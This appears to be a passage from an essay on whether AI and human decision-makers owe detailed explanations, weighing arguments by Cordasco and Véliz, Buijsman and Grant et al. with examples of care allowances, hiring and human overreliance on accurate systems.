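Cordasco and Véliz find that explaining decisions in detail conflicts with making them well when humans decide, and they find a similar conflict in AI systems. They argue that a general right to detailed explanations would therefore systematically lower the quality of decisions, so they justify such explanations by appealing to legality, fairness and trust instead of informed self-advocacy.

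Cordasco and Véliz's argument applies to people as well as machines, so they have to accept its consequences for both. It would excuse the museum's panel from giving a detailed explanation, unless one of the other grounds required it. An English court reached a similar result over the dental institute's research rating. But an official who applies a statute doesn't have to discover the criteria, because the legislature has already chosen them, and legality requires him to show that he followed them. The parent would still be entitled to reasons. If Cordasco and Véliz are right, the older legal duty is a firmer basis for the parent's claim than self-advocacy is.

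Defenders of self-advocacy can reply that the right philosophers base on it usually requires only a high-level account of the rules, and already has an exception for intolerable burdens. They can also reply that the museum could say what it hoped a new director would achieve without proving that it had picked the best person.

It's also hard to show that an unexplained decision was more accurate if nobody can state the criteria. The museum can see after five years how its director has done, but it will never know how the rejected candidates would have done. Lending is different because the bank knows it wants borrowers to repay and can check whether they did, at least for the loans it made. But it still has to discover what predicts repayment.

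### Accurate systems and the people who use them

Some philosophers who write about medicine argue that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation, because choosing a less accurate one would leave more patients with the wrong diagnosis. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that even people who care only about results should often want explanations, because a system's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with its help.

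In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help they were right 55.5 percent of the time. Other participants could change their answers after seeing the output of an AI system that was 86 percent accurate, but they were right only 53.9 percent of the time, because they usually kept their original answer when they disagreed with the system.

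People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse and put in less effort than those whose system was 75 percent accurate.

It's less clear that explanations would solve this problem. Buijsman admits that lists of important factors and counterfactual explanations have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions. He adds that they didn't help people predict what the system would do next, and infers that they don't really help people understand it. In a few studies, explanations designed for the particular task did reduce overreliance. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about accuracy scores than as a case for the explanations that engineers now produce.

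He also disputes that explainable models have to be less accurate, since several empirical studies have found no clear trade-off. These findings don't refute Cordasco and Véliz, who are concerned specifically with open-ended decisions, but they do mean an authority can't assume that an opaque model will perform better.

Buijsman accepts that people who care only about results have no objection to an opaque system if it leads to better decisions overall. But he thinks other things matter too, and recommends keeping opaque systems at a distance from the final decision. For example, a health insurer uses AI to screen claims. If a claim scores high enough, the company pays it automatically. Otherwise an employee assesses it without help from AI, and many of these claims succeed too. Whenever the company rejects a claim, a person can explain why.

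The care authority could use a model of this kind to approve allowances but never to refuse them. Its officials would write every refusal themselves, after weighing the medical evidence. They would still know that the model had not approved the claims they were reviewing, which might make them suspicious. The insurer tries to prevent this by presenting such claims to its staff as complicated cases that need human attention. Under this arrangement, the duty to give reasons still applies in full, and if the model wrongly approves a claim, the authority bears the cost rather than a family.

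### What consideration requires

An authority could make the right decision and give a sound argument for it without anyone having thought about the family concerned. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that this can be a wrong in itself. They say decision-makers owe decision-subjects "duties of consideration". Roughly, the epistemic duties cover how a decision-maker forms beliefs about someone, and the practical duties cover how it takes that person into account when deciding what to do. Automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and Grant and colleagues think this counts heavily against using opaque ones.

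Suppose the parent's claim was bound to fail under the statute, and the authority refused it because of the fraud score without anyone opening the specialist's report. The decision would be correct, and the authority could find a good justification for it. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would have no complaint. But the authority would never have considered whether this child needed care at home. Sarid and Ben-Zvi would also object, because they think giving reasons respects people's agency in a way that good outcomes can't.

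The objection applies equally to people. An official who refused the claim by tossing a coin would have failed to consider the child even if refusal was the right decision. So this argument supports the duty of judges and officials to give reasons, and it extends to the loan and parole decisions that Grant and colleagues use as examples.

A duty to consider someone's case doesn't necessarily favour people over machines. A model that processes every page of a file may use more of the evidence than an overworked official. Defenders of opaque models could say that this is enough to count as consideration. Critics could answer that considering a case means understanding why the evidence matters, and that a fraud score is no evidence of such understanding.

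Whichever side is right, a duty of consideration can't replace an explanation. The parent wasn't present when the authority decided, so without a truthful account of what it relied on, they have almost no way of knowing whether anyone considered the claim.
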